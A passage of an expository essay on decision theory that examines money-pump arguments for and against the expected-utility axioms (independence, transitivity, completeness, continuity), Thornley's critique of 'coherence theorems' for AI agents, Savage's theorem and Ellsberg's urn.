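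Suppose the theory does supply a ranking, and the agent plans to keep the $100. After tails, only the additive bet remains. That bet is worth taking when judged afresh, so the agent needs to be resolute and faces Gustafsson's dilemma like anyone else. Kendiukhov replies that the agent's preference was always about the whole trajectory and never changes. This is Machina's answer, and it needs the same defence, because facts about growth rates don't explain why a process that can no longer happen should affect the choice. Expected utility maximisers also stick to their plans, and, as a further commenter pointed out, the post gives no case in which an agent following the theory would keep to a plan it would reject if it judged afresh.

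Lawson's *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) derives ergodicity economics from axioms, including one called independence. This doesn't show that the theory satisfies VNM's axiom, because Lawson's mixtures blend two streams of wealth instead of leaving it to chance which one occurs. Under his axiom, if you prefer asset A to asset B, you should prefer a portfolio of A and C to a portfolio of B and C. But B might combine better with C because it does well when C does badly. The argument from exclusiveness gives some support to VNM's axiom but none to Lawson's, because you hold both assets at once.

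Lawson also discusses an experiment by Meder and colleagues, in which people's choices fitted logarithmic utility when bets multiplied their wealth and linear utility when bets added to or subtracted from it. Supporters of ergodicity economics took this as evidence for their theory. Lawson reports Doctor, Wakker and Wang's objection that a fair comparison would apply expected utility over many periods, not to one bet at a time.

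### Do people carry out such plans?

Whether people are in fact resolute is something experimenters can test. Recall the person who prefers a sure $40 to a 70% chance of $100, but a 7% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $40. An experimenter can offer this choice in four ways:

1. The person chooses between a 10% chance of $40 and a 7% chance of $100, each described as a single gamble.
2. A first draw will end the game with probability 90%. Before the draw, the person commits to either the $40 or the 70% chance of $100, in case the game continues.
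3. The person makes the same choice after the draw, if the game continues.
4. The person simply chooses between $40 and a 70% chance of $100.

This person chooses differently in versions 1 and 4, so their choice must change somewhere in between. If it changes between versions 1 and 2, they don't treat a two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent as the same. If it changes between 2 and 3, they would abandon their plan when the time came. If it changes between 3 and 4, their choice depends on what might have happened, as McClennen and Machina allow.

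Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of dynamic choice that can help locate the change. Their experiment used real money and did not presuppose any of the principles. People violated timing independence, which requires them to make the same choice whether they commit before the uncertainty resolves or choose afterwards. This violation corresponds to a change between versions 2 and 3. A resolute chooser would satisfy timing independence, so the result suggests that resoluteness doesn't explain how people in general handle these problems.

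Hey and Paradiso, in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, measured how people valued three problems that offered the same strategies but differed in when the uncertainty was resolved. People valued the three differently, and Hey and Paradiso concluded that timing independence is an inappropriate assumption. A sophisticated chooser who expected to abandon a plan would have a reason to prefer committing early. But so would someone who merely dislikes waiting to decide, and that person need not violate independence.

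The assumption linking versions 1 and 2 also fails for some people. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested independence and the dynamic principles on the same subjects, and found that the size of the probabilities is an important factor in whether people treat two-stage gambles like their one-stage equivalents. Someone who never saw the short list and the two-stage game as the same problem can therefore show the common-ratio effect without being resolute, sophisticated or naive.

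A change between versions 3 and 4 is the hardest to interpret. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, point out that emotions can affect how people take risks, which gives separability another way to fail. Someone who has just survived a draw that usually ends the game may feel lucky and become bolder, or feel that they now have something to lose. In the television game *Deal or No Deal*, contestants' willingness to take risks seems to vary with their earlier luck. The past influences such people, but they aren't carrying out a plan, and they might not approve of the influence if they noticed it.

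Gustafsson cites a 2016 finding by Arkes and colleagues that people do not let themselves be money pumped continuously. He isn't troubled by this, since someone who changes their preferences to stop the losses seems to have learned the argument's intended lesson. But a resolute chooser would also stop paying, without changing how they rank gambles at the outset. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could offer them Allais's gambles again. The person who changed their preferences would now choose consistently with independence, while the resolute chooser would still pick gambles 1 and 4.

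## Are completeness, transitivity and continuity better founded than independence?

Many critics of independence, including Kendiukhov, keep the other three axioms. This makes sense only if those axioms have better support. The money pump against violators of independence assumes separability, so we should ask whether the arguments for the other axioms assume it too.

### Circular preferences

Gustafsson begins his defence of the axioms with an example from a 1955 paper, which credits it to Norman Dalkey, who had also explained the gap in VNM's book. A dean has three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500. But you prefer C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. You start with A and pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, another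 $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. You are now $60 poorer and hold the contract you began with.

If you know that the dean will make exactly these three offers, you can avoid this. You foresee that you would buy A back at the end, so you stop at C, which you prefer to A. To catch people who look ahead, Gustafsson changes the order of the offers:

1. You can pay $20 to keep A and hear no more offers.
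2. If you refuse, you can swap A for B for free.
3. If you refuse again, you can swap A for C for free.

At the third offer you would take C. At the second, you would therefore be choosing between B and C, so you would take B. At the first, you would be choosing between B and A less $20, so you would pay the $20 to keep A. Yet you could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

This money pump assumes that you know all the offers, that your preferences stay the same, and that you would pay at least a little for something you prefer. It also assumes separability, because without it a resolute person could plan to refuse every offer and then do so. Gustafsson's argument against outright reversals, which violate the weakest version of independence, uses the same premises with a different decision tree. Someone who gives up circular preferences because of the money pump therefore can't dismiss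 the argument against reversals just because it assumes separability.

But circular preferences also cause trouble without any sequence of choices. If the dean puts all three contracts on the desk and tells you to take one, you will prefer another contract to whichever you take. People who follow Buchak's theory are never in this position with a finite number of options, because Buchak's formula gives each option a single value. They always have a best plan to follow resolutely, whereas someone with circular preferences needs a further rule just to pick a plan.

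Circular preferences can still come from a sensible-looking method. Suppose you prefer one flat to another if it is better on at least two of rent, size and location. Flat A ranks first, second and third on these criteria, flat B second, third and first, and flat C third, first and second. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The method works well for comparing two flats but doesn't determine which of the three to rent.

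### From no circles to transitivity

Transitivity requires more than the absence of circular preferences. Suppose you like sweet coffee but can't taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes. You are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but you prefer three lumps to one. None of the money pumps so far works on you, because you have only one strict preference.

Gustafsson's solution is to offer gambles on three events, one of which must happen:

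| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Gamble Y | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble Z | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

X is better than Y if event 1 happens and just as good otherwise, so you should prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, you should prefer Y to Z and Z to X. These preferences are circular, which lets the dean take your money.

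If the events are equally likely, VNM's framework gives a shorter argument. All three gambles offer the same chance of each cup, so they are the same lottery, and nobody can prefer a lottery to itself. Transitivity here follows from dominance and the assumption that only probabilities matter. Allais accepted both, but a regret theorist would reject the assumption about probabilities.

You can also violate transitivity by liking A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, while being unable to compare A with C. The gambles don't rule this out, so Gustafsson's argument for transitivity depends on completeness. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality doesn't require completeness and therefore doesn't require transitivity either. He thinks a weaker condition is enough, Suzumura consistency, which forbids any circle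 of "at least as good as" judgments that contains a strict preference. Gustafsson can defend that condition without assuming completeness.

### Options a person can't compare

The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, even as a standard for rational people. A person can satisfy completeness without having considered every pair of lotteries. Gustafsson compares a person's preferences to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. But a person might think carefully about two options and still be unable to rank them.

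Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. If the graduate were indifferent between a law job and a place in an orchestra, an extra $1,000 with the law job would make her prefer it. If she can't compare them, she may still be unable to rank them after the extra money is added.

Suppose she has an offer of the law job with a $3,000 bonus. She can swap it for the orchestra, and then swap the orchestra for the law job with a $2,000 bonus. She can't rank the orchestra against either law offer, so neither swap goes against her preferences. But if she makes both, she ends up with the same job and $1,000 less.

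Unlike the professor with circular preferences, she doesn't have to make these swaps. Thornley, in a 2023 forum post about whether advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility, proposed a policy that protects her. Under it, she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she has swapped the larger law offer for the orchestra, she refuses the smaller law offer.

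This policy never makes her act against a preference if she knows what offers are coming, looks ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy forbids an option because it is worse than one she turned down, and the only other option left is worse still. By transitivity, both are worse than the one she turned down, so she would have foreseen this and not turned that one down.

The policy violates separability, because the graduate's choice depends on an offer that is no longer available. Gustafsson objects that the lost offer is a sunk cost. But the policy is much less demanding than resolute choice is for someone who violates independence. The graduate only has to refuse a law job that she doesn't prefer to the orchestra, while the resolute person must refuse a 10/11 chance of $5 million that they would otherwise prefer to the sure million.

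As worded, the policy can forbid every available option when chance is involved. Suppose you turn down $40 for a 90% chance of $100, lose, and then can choose between $10 and nothing. Both options are worse than the $40, so the policy forbids both. The natural repair is to compare whole plans, since "gamble, and take the $10 if I lose" is a better plan than "gamble, and refuse the $10 if I lose". *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, another post about artificial agents, develops a formal rule for choosing between plans, designed to stop an agent with incomplete preferences from accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains.

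### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the two swaps are a poor way to exploit the graduate, since she might stop at the orchestra. He therefore constructs a longer sequence, in which she begins with the $3,000 law offer and can take one of four alternatives:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Law with $2,000 | Second offer |
| Second | Law with $1,000 | Third offer |
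| Third | Orchestra with $1,000 | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | Orchestra with no bonus | Law with $3,000 |

She can't rank any of the law options against either orchestra option. At the fourth offer, she might therefore choose the orchestra with no bonus. At the third, she would take the orchestra with $1,000, because this avoids that risk and gives up nothing she prefers. At the second, she is in effect choosing between law with $1,000 and the orchestra with $1,000, and might choose either. At the first, she accepts law with $2,000 to avoid ending up with law with $1,000, although she could have kept law with $3,000 by refusing every offer.

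This argument needs several premises that the money pump for circular preferences doesn't. One is that if a small loss on one side fails to settle a comparison, some small loss on the other side must fail to settle it too. Another is a principle of precaution, that the agent must avoid a later choice that could leave her worse off than stopping now but couldn't leave her better off.

Gustafsson derives this principle from further assumptions. He holds that if a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. He also holds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the person will do later. If the graduate would be irrational to make both swaps in the shorter sequence, and separability implies that the second swap is not irrational, then the first must be irrational, even if she would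 have stopped at the orchestra.

She doesn't seem to need this precaution if she controls the later choice. She could decide not to take an offer worse than one she has refused, and be confident that she'll keep to that decision. Gustafsson replies that the argument assumes nothing about her confidence, and that to say she would be irrational to break her rule later is to deny separability. That is correct, but she denies it only where her preferences allow either choice. Completeness is therefore harder to defend with a money pump than the ban on reversals.

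### Is there a theorem that settles the matter?

Thornley was replying to writers on AI safety who cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. Dominated strategies don't appear in VNM's theorem, and money-pump arguments depend on assumptions that may be false. He traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which, he said, Steve Omohundro overlooked completeness and mistook the absence of circular preferences for transitivity.

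Several readers objected to the definition, but the dispute is mainly about words. They use "coherence theorem" for any result showing that an agent that follows certain principles has some further property, which includes VNM's theorem.

Another reader argued that an agent following Thornley's policy would come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Each choice between options it can't rank restricts its later choices, and after enough choices it may have little freedom left. But the ranking it appears to have would depend on the order of the offers it received, so its incomplete preferences would still have affected what it did.

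The post *Why Not Subagents?* retracts John Wentworth's earlier defence of incomplete preferences and argues that they do lead to a dominated strategy. In its example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

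They could do better with a contract under which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain on average. The post concludes that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. It also notes that John and David might not agree on a contract if they expected different offers, and that they plan ahead when they write the contract but not when they trade.

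In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley replied that the example considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. The pair could also accept some swaps between pizzas they can't jointly rank, as long as they never went back to a pizza worse than one they had given up. The example shows that a bad rule for choosing can disadvantage an agent, but an argument for completeness would have to show that every rule for acting on incomplete preferences does so.

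### More than one utility function

If we drop completeness but keep the other axioms, with a suitably strong form of continuity, we get a set of utility functions instead of one. A person likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B exactly when A has at least as much expected utility under every function in the set. The graduate might have one function that ranks all the law offers above the orchestra offers and another that does the reverse, while both rank a bigger bonus above a smaller one for the same job. She then has no single score that always identifies a best option.

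In 1988 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that dropping independence while keeping a complete ranking causes trouble in sequences of choices, whereas dropping completeness while keeping independence need not. His test was to replace something a person would choose later with something they find exactly as good, and see whether this changes what they do now.

The person with r(p) = p² fails the test. In the money pump, they paid a fee to avoid being offered a 10/11 chance of $5 million in place of their million, a chance they would value at about 1.65 after the spin. If the exploiter instead offered a sure prize that they also valued at 1.65, refusing to pay the fee would be worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, up from 0.9901. They would pay to prevent the first offer but welcome the second, although they would be indifferent between the two after the spin.

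Someone with a set of utility functions passes this test. If they are indifferent between two options, every function in the set gives both the same expected utility, so replacing one with the other changes nothing earlier in the tree.

Dropping completeness also lets a person make Allais's choices without violating independence. Let u($0) = 0 and u($1M) = 1, and suppose the person can't decide whether u($5M) is 1.05 or 2. Gambles 1 and 3 have higher expected utility if it is 1.05, and gambles 2 and 4 if it is 2. The person therefore has no preference between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and can choose 1 and 4. But independence still rules out strictly preferring 1 to 2 and 4 to 3, as many people say they do.

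Hammond replied to Seidenfeld in the same year with a tree that causes trouble for incomplete preferences. The graduate must first choose which pair of offers to see:

- law with $2,000, or the orchestra with $1,000;
- law with $3,000, or the orchestra with no bonus.

Whichever pair she picks, her preferences allow but never require her to take an offer that is worse than one in the other pair. She can instead take the orchestra if she picks the first pair, or the law job if she picks the second. So a limited form of Seidenfeld's comparison holds. The graduate can avoid a loss without refusing anything she prefers, whereas a violator of independence can avoid one only by letting the past change what they would otherwise choose.

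### When incomplete preferences conflict with independence

Keeping independence without completeness creates a problem that Seidenfeld's test doesn't detect. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives the example of someone who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. They can't compare what they have now with gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or with gaining four oranges and losing two apples. A coin toss decides which of these trades they make. On average, the toss gains them one apple and one orange, which they would certainly like.

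If they have a set of utility functions, they may have to prefer the toss. Suppose one function counts an orange as worth three apples, and the other counts an apple as worth three oranges:

| | Oranges count triple | Apples count triple |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 4 apples, lose 2 oranges | −2 | 10 |
| Gain 4 oranges, lose 2 apples | 10 | −2 |
| Coin toss between them | 4 | 4 |
| No trade | 0 | 0 |

Both functions rank the toss above no trade. But however the coin lands, the person ends up with something they don't prefer to what they had. Preferring the toss therefore violates Lederman's principle of negative dominance, which says that one lottery is better than another only if at least one possible outcome of the first is better than at least one possible outcome of the second.

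When preferences are complete, negative dominance is hard to deny, because it then amounts to saying that if every outcome of one lottery is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first lottery is at least as good as the second. Lederman thinks negative dominance is just as plausible when preferences are incomplete.

His proof shows that the conflict doesn't depend on averaging apples and oranges. It assumes only that an even chance of gaining or losing the same number of apples is exactly as good as no change, and similarly for oranges. Independence then implies that a lottery with a 25% chance each of gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges or losing four oranges is as good as no change.

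We can improve this lottery by adding four oranges to the outcome that loses four apples, and four apples to the outcome that loses four oranges. By independence, the new lottery is better than no change. Two of its outcomes gain four oranges, one with no change in apples and the other with a loss of four. Together they are as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples for certain. The other two outcomes are similarly as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges for certain. Independence lets us replace each pair with its certain equivalent, which gives the original coin toss. So the toss is better than no trade, which violates negative dominance.

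A person with such preferences must give up either independence or negative dominance. Lederman develops a consistent theory that gives up independence. His reason for giving it up has no obvious connection to caution about risk, so it doesn't support the Allais preferences.

He argues informally for negative dominance by saying that the person will get only one of the lottery's outcomes, not the lottery itself. Samuelson used a similar argument, the argument from exclusiveness, to defend independence. Here the reasoning counts against independence, and we should be just as careful with it.

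Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the law offer and which the orchestra offer, and someone adds $1 to the left box. Both boxes give the graduate the same chance of each offer, but the left one adds a dollar, so stochastic dominance favours it. Yet however the coin landed, she can't rank the left box's contents against the right's. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she should prefer the left box anyway. Negative dominance allows this, because law with an extra dollar is better than law without it. But if she should prefer the left box, a preference between gambles can't be ruled out just because she will get only one outcome and won't prefer it to the alternative.

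### A penny, a dollar and death

Suppose someone prefers a dollar to a penny, and a penny to death. They violate continuity if they would take the penny rather than accept any risk of death, however small, for the dollar. Most people don't follow such a rule, since they would cross a quiet road to pick up a dollar. This leaves open whether someone who did follow it would be making a mistake.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that dropping continuity doesn't require giving up expected utility. A person who satisfies completeness, transitivity and the two-way version of independence ranks lotteries using a list of utility functions in order of priority. They compare two lotteries by expected utility according to the first function, and use the second only to break a tie, the third only if the tie remains, and so on. With finitely many outcomes, the list is finite.

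For the person with the penny, the first function could give death 0 and both sums of money 1. The penny scores 1, and a dollar with a one-in-a-trillion risk of death scores slightly less, so they take the penny. The second function scores a dollar higher than a penny, but it matters only when the risks of death are exactly equal, which in real life they hardly ever are. This person would therefore choose almost every meal and journey solely by its effect on their chance of survival.

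Someone who follows Hausner's list has strange preferences but is hard to exploit. They satisfy independence, so a chance event doesn't reverse their preferences between plans. Gustafsson accepts that a rule giving absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes can satisfy the axioms other than continuity and be safe from any money pump that leads to a sure loss.

He therefore offers what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose the person faces a gamble that will almost certainly give them a dollar but carries a tiny risk of death. They prefer a penny for certain to this gamble, and 50 cents for certain to a penny, so they would pay 50 cents to remove the risk, however small it was. An exploiter can therefore collect 50 cents for a change that almost certainly makes no difference.

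In the mirror-image case, someone would give up a fixed amount for any chance, however small, of some wonderful outcome. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in the chances, but he grants that this principle may be less plausible than the ban on paying for nothing. He calls it fanatical to pay any finite sum for a tiny increase in the chance of something good, but allows that infinite differences in preference might justify it. The person who pays 50 cents gets a slightly better chance of staying alive, which is what they care about most.

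## Do the objections carry over when probabilities are derived from preferences?

VNM's axioms apply to lotteries with known probabilities. People usually have to judge for themselves how likely things are, so another family of theorems derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences alone. Some people who accept these theorems think the dispute over independence is a problem only for VNM.

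A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, which Grue_Slinky posted on an AI safety research forum in about 2019, argued that independence isn't a real coherence condition. (The comment calls it "independence of irrelevant alternatives" but describes VNM's axiom.) Someone who violates the axiom may pay to move a switch and then pay to move it back. The commenter said this is a clear loss only if the stated probabilities are correct, because someone might instead believe that moving the switch changes the odds and makes the trade worthwhile.

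The commenter compared the money pump to statistical arbitrage, in which a trader relies on a model of how prices usually behave and profits only if the model is right. In true arbitrage, the profit is certain because the trader buys something in one market and sells it at once for more in another. The commenter's example of statistical arbitrage was Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund run by the finance theorists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, among others. MacKenzie recounts in *Arbitrage* that adverse price movements nearly bankrupted the fund in August and September 1998.

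Another participant replied that VNM's theorem needs only one source of chance whose probabilities are well understood, such as a coin that people have tossed many times. We can then use bets on the coin to measure a person's probabilities for everything else. But this participant went too far in conceding that violating independence is incoherent only if the probabilities are objective or known to be equal.

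### Which losses depend on the probabilities?

In the earlier example, a person with r(p) = p² has an 11% chance of being offered a swap for their $1 million, and pays a fee to cancel the offer instead of refusing it. They would have ended up richer wherever the spinner stopped if they had kept the fee and refused any offer, so we don't need to know the true chances to see that they lost money.

The person's own probabilities do affect whether they pay. With the fee used before, they pay if they think the chance of getting the offer is between 4% and 18%. If they think it is 30%, they value keeping the fee and accepting the swap at about 1.02, so they don't pay. An exploiter who misjudged their beliefs would then have to make a very bad trade, giving them a 10/11 chance of $5 million in exchange for $1 million. So the exploiter's risk depends on what the person believes, not on how the spinner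 behaves. Similarly, a bookmaker making a Dutch book has to know which bets a person will accept, but not who will win the race.

The same is true of the switch. A person who moves it and then moves it back is one or two cents poorer than if they had left it alone, whatever the die shows. This assumes that moving the switch has no effect on the die. Otherwise, comparing options state by state can go badly wrong. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, and that either way she would rather not have spent the week revising. This fails because revising makes her more likely to pass. Someone who thinks that the switch affects the die can reject the pump for the same reason, but they could also reject any other dominance argument, including a Dutch book whose bets affected the race. The exploiter can deal with this worry by rolling the die in advance and keeping it covered.

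The objection is stronger against the coin-toss pump that Gustafsson adapted from Raiffa. In this pump, a person with Allais preferences pays to swap gamble 3 for gamble 4 on heads and gamble 2 for gamble 1 on tails. They have paid for nothing in the sense that their overall chances are unchanged, which is true only if the coin is fair. If heads has a 20% chance, the swaps reduce the chance of getting nothing from 18.6% to 18%, and the chance of $5 million from 8% to 2%. The person with r(p) = p² values the result at 0.673, compared with 0.669 for the original gambles, so they have bought something they want. Gustafsson's extra offer, to cancel both swaps for half the price, produces a loss in every state. But the argument that the person must take this offer still depends on them believing that the coin is fair.

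Some pumps resemble statistical arbitrage, but the spinner pump doesn't. Its weak point is separability, whether the probabilities come from a physicist or from the person's own judgment.

### Measuring beliefs with a fair coin

Suppose someone prefers prize A to prize B, and finds a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B exactly as good as getting A if it rains and B if it doesn't. The second participant proposed inferring that this person gives rain a probability of 60%.

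The first commenter objected that an agent needn't have one part that works out probabilities and another that chooses, and gave the example of a Kalman filter, which estimates something like a vehicle's position from a series of noisy measurements. If we can't separate the two parts, the commenter argued, we can't construct lotteries with known probabilities for the agent to choose between. But we can derive probabilities from an agent's choices without looking inside it. To find out whether it treats the faces of a die as equally likely, for example, we can offer it a prize on any face and see whether it cares which.

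A more serious difficulty is that the method gives a number for each event without guaranteeing that the numbers follow the rules of probability. In a race between three horses, a person might match a bet on horse A to a 50% chance of the prize, a bet on horse B to a 20% chance, and a bet that either A or B will win to a 60% chance. If these numbers were probabilities, the third would have to be 70%, the sum of the first two.

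Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann solved this problem in 1963 by keeping independence. In their theory, an option assigns a lottery with known probabilities to each state of the world. For example, an option might give a 30% chance of $100 if horse A wins and an 80% chance if it loses. Mixing two options means mixing their lotteries state by state, and independence applies to these mixtures. Fishburn and Wakker note that Rubin, who first stated the two-way version of independence, had used such options in 1949 and derived an earlier form of the theorem.

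An example shows how independence makes the derived probabilities additive. A fair coin decides whether you get a bet on A or a bet on B, each for $100.

1. You find the first bet as good as a 50% chance of $100 and the second as good as a 20% chance. By independence, you can replace each bet with its equivalent, so the coin toss is as good as a 35% chance.
2. The same toss gives you an even chance of $100 if A wins, an even chance if B wins, and nothing if C wins. You would get exactly this from a toss between nothing and a bet on "A or B".
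3. By independence, that toss is worth half of whatever chance you match to the bet on "A or B". Since half of it is 35%, the whole is 70%.

The argument assumes that it makes no difference whether the coin lands before or after the race, which Anscombe and Aumann also assumed. They needed two more conditions. One says that an option whose lottery is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the other says that the person isn't indifferent between everything. A person who meets all the conditions has a utility function u and exactly one set of probabilities P, and ranks each option f by

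the sum over states s of P(s) × (the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in s).

Objections to independence also apply to this theorem. An option that assigns the same lottery to every state is effectively a VNM lottery, so Allais preferences between such options still violate the axiom. The theorem also uses independence to show that the person's beliefs can be represented as probabilities.

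### Savage's theorem

Savage's theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) doesn't take probabilities as given. It starts with states of the world, consequences and acts. A state describes everything that affects the consequence of each act. An act assigns a consequence to each state, as a bet assigns a payoff to each possible winner of a race. Pawitan and Lee point out that the race may already be over, as long as the person choosing doesn't know the result.

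Savage's first axiom requires a complete and transitive ranking of acts. His second is the sure-thing principle, which he introduced with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. He concludes that he should buy it now. Savage knew of no other principle of decision beyond pure logic "that finds such ready acceptance".

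The formal principle looks quite different. Take an event E and four acts f, g, f′ and g′. Suppose that

- if E occurs, f gives the same result as f′, and g gives the same result as g′;
- if E does not occur, f gives the same result as g, and f′ gives the same result as g′.

Then f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽ g′. In plainer terms, where two acts have the same result, replacing that result with another shared result must not change which act the person prefers. Pawitan and Lee give an example with three horses, where E is the event that A or B wins:

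| Act | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Someone who would rather bet on A than on B must also prefer a bet on "A or C" to a bet on "B or C".

Pawitan and Lee complain that the businessman compares only two acts, while the principle concerns four, and that his story better illustrates dominance. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but the story and the principle are connected. Savage defines what the businessman would prefer if he knew that the Republican would win by comparing buying with not buying in the Republican case while holding the Democratic case fixed. The sure-thing principle ensures that the preference is the same whatever the Democratic case is fixed at. Buying whoever wins is then at least as good as buying only if the Democrat wins, because the two differ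 only in the Republican case, where he would buy. Buying only if the Democrat wins is at least as good as never buying, because these differ only in the Democratic case, where he would also buy. By transitivity, buying whoever wins is at least as good as never buying.

Someone who follows Buchak's theory can reject the first step, because the property could turn out well or badly under either president. The businessman's two answers are then preferences between gambles, so the earlier objection to counting lottery tickets as consequences applies.

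### From choices to probabilities

Savage says that a person considers A more likely than B if they would rather receive a prize when A happens than when B happens. Another of his axioms requires this preference to be the same whatever the prize is. The sure-thing principle then makes these comparisons behave like comparisons of probability. As in the horse example, if A is more likely than B, "A or C" must be more likely than "B or C".

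To get from comparisons to numbers, Savage assumes that we can divide the possible states into events as small as we like. Suppose a person will toss a coin ten times and is equally happy to stake a prize on any of the 1,024 possible sequences. They would rather stake it on rain tomorrow than on 307 of the sequences, but would rather stake it on 308 of them than on rain. Their probability of rain must lie between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, so it is about 30%. More tosses would narrow the range. Their willingness to bet equally on any sequence shows that they treat the coin as fair, so nobody has to tell them that it is.

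With his remaining axioms, Savage proved that such a person has exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function, and prefers the act with the higher expected utility. These probabilities are derived from preferences, so they can differ from what we would ordinarily call the person's beliefs. Pawitan and Lee mention someone who doesn't care what happens to his wealth after he dies. All bets for money are equally good to him if he dies, so his death is a "null" event in Savage's theory and has probability zero, although he may know that he could die tomorrow.

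Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* points out that Savage's theorem, like VNM's, doesn't mention exploitation or dominated strategies. Deriving the probabilities from preferences makes the theorem more general but doesn't turn its axioms into coherence conditions.

### The Allais choices without any probabilities

In Savage's version of Allais's gambles, with a hundred numbered tickets, let E be the event that the draw produces one of tickets 1 to 11. Gambles 1 and 3 give the same results if E occurs, as do gambles 2 and 4. If E doesn't occur, gambles 1 and 2 both pay $1 million, while gambles 3 and 4 both pay nothing. The sure-thing principle therefore applies to these four gambles, and anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3 violates it.

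This argument doesn't rely on each ticket having a 1% chance. A person who believed that someone had tampered with the drum and that ticket 1 was almost certain to come up would still violate the sure-thing principle by choosing gambles 1 and 4. The conflict between Allais preferences and the axioms therefore doesn't depend on the probabilities being objective or correct, or even on the person assigning probabilities at all.

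The numbered tickets matter because they put the shared results in the same states. With a separate drum for each gamble, we would again need to assume that only the probabilities of the prizes matter. VNM's framework assumes this from the outset, while Savage derives it. In that respect, Savage's axioms are less open to the objection that they assume too much. But someone who rejects independence because of Allais's problem has the same reason to reject the sure-thing principle.

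### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published a problem that goes further than Allais's. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each of which is black or yellow. Nobody tells you how many of the 60 are black. You will draw one ball at random, and there are four bets:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
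| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know red has a one-third chance. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance. The two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle.

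Suppose that the person does have probabilities for the three colours and always wants the best chance of $100. The first choice requires

P(red) > P(black).

The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) leaves

P(black) > P(red).

No single set of probabilities satisfies both conditions, so none can explain Ellsberg's choices. In Allais's problem we reached a contradiction by assuming that people average utilities, so we could avoid it by changing how they combine probabilities with utilities. In Ellsberg's we assumed only that a better chance of $100 is preferable to a worse one, and every theory that respects stochastic dominance implies this. Buchak's risk function doesn't help, because no weighting of the two probabilities can make each larger than the other.

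Such a person might have a range of probabilities. Suppose they think that there are between 15 and 45 black balls, and judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. This is a simple case of a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. The lowest chance is one-third for red and one-sixth for black, and it is two-thirds for "black or yellow" and one-half for "red or yellow". Someone following this rule therefore makes the usual choices.

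This person departs from Anscombe and Aumann by violating independence. They value a bet that pays $100 on black, or one that pays $100 on yellow, the same as a one-sixth chance of $100, but they value a bet on "black or yellow" the same as a two-thirds chance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they get the bet on black or the bet on yellow. Independence requires the toss to be worth a one-sixth chance, since each bet is. But the toss gives them an even chance of $100 whenever the ball isn't red, which comes to a one-third chance overall, however many black balls there are. They will hold only one of the two bets, yet the possibility of getting the other improves the whole prospect because it cancels out the effect of the unknown proportion of black to yellow balls. This is a clearer case of two exclusive prospects complementing each other than any that Allais's gambles provide.

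### Are Ellsberg's choices rational?

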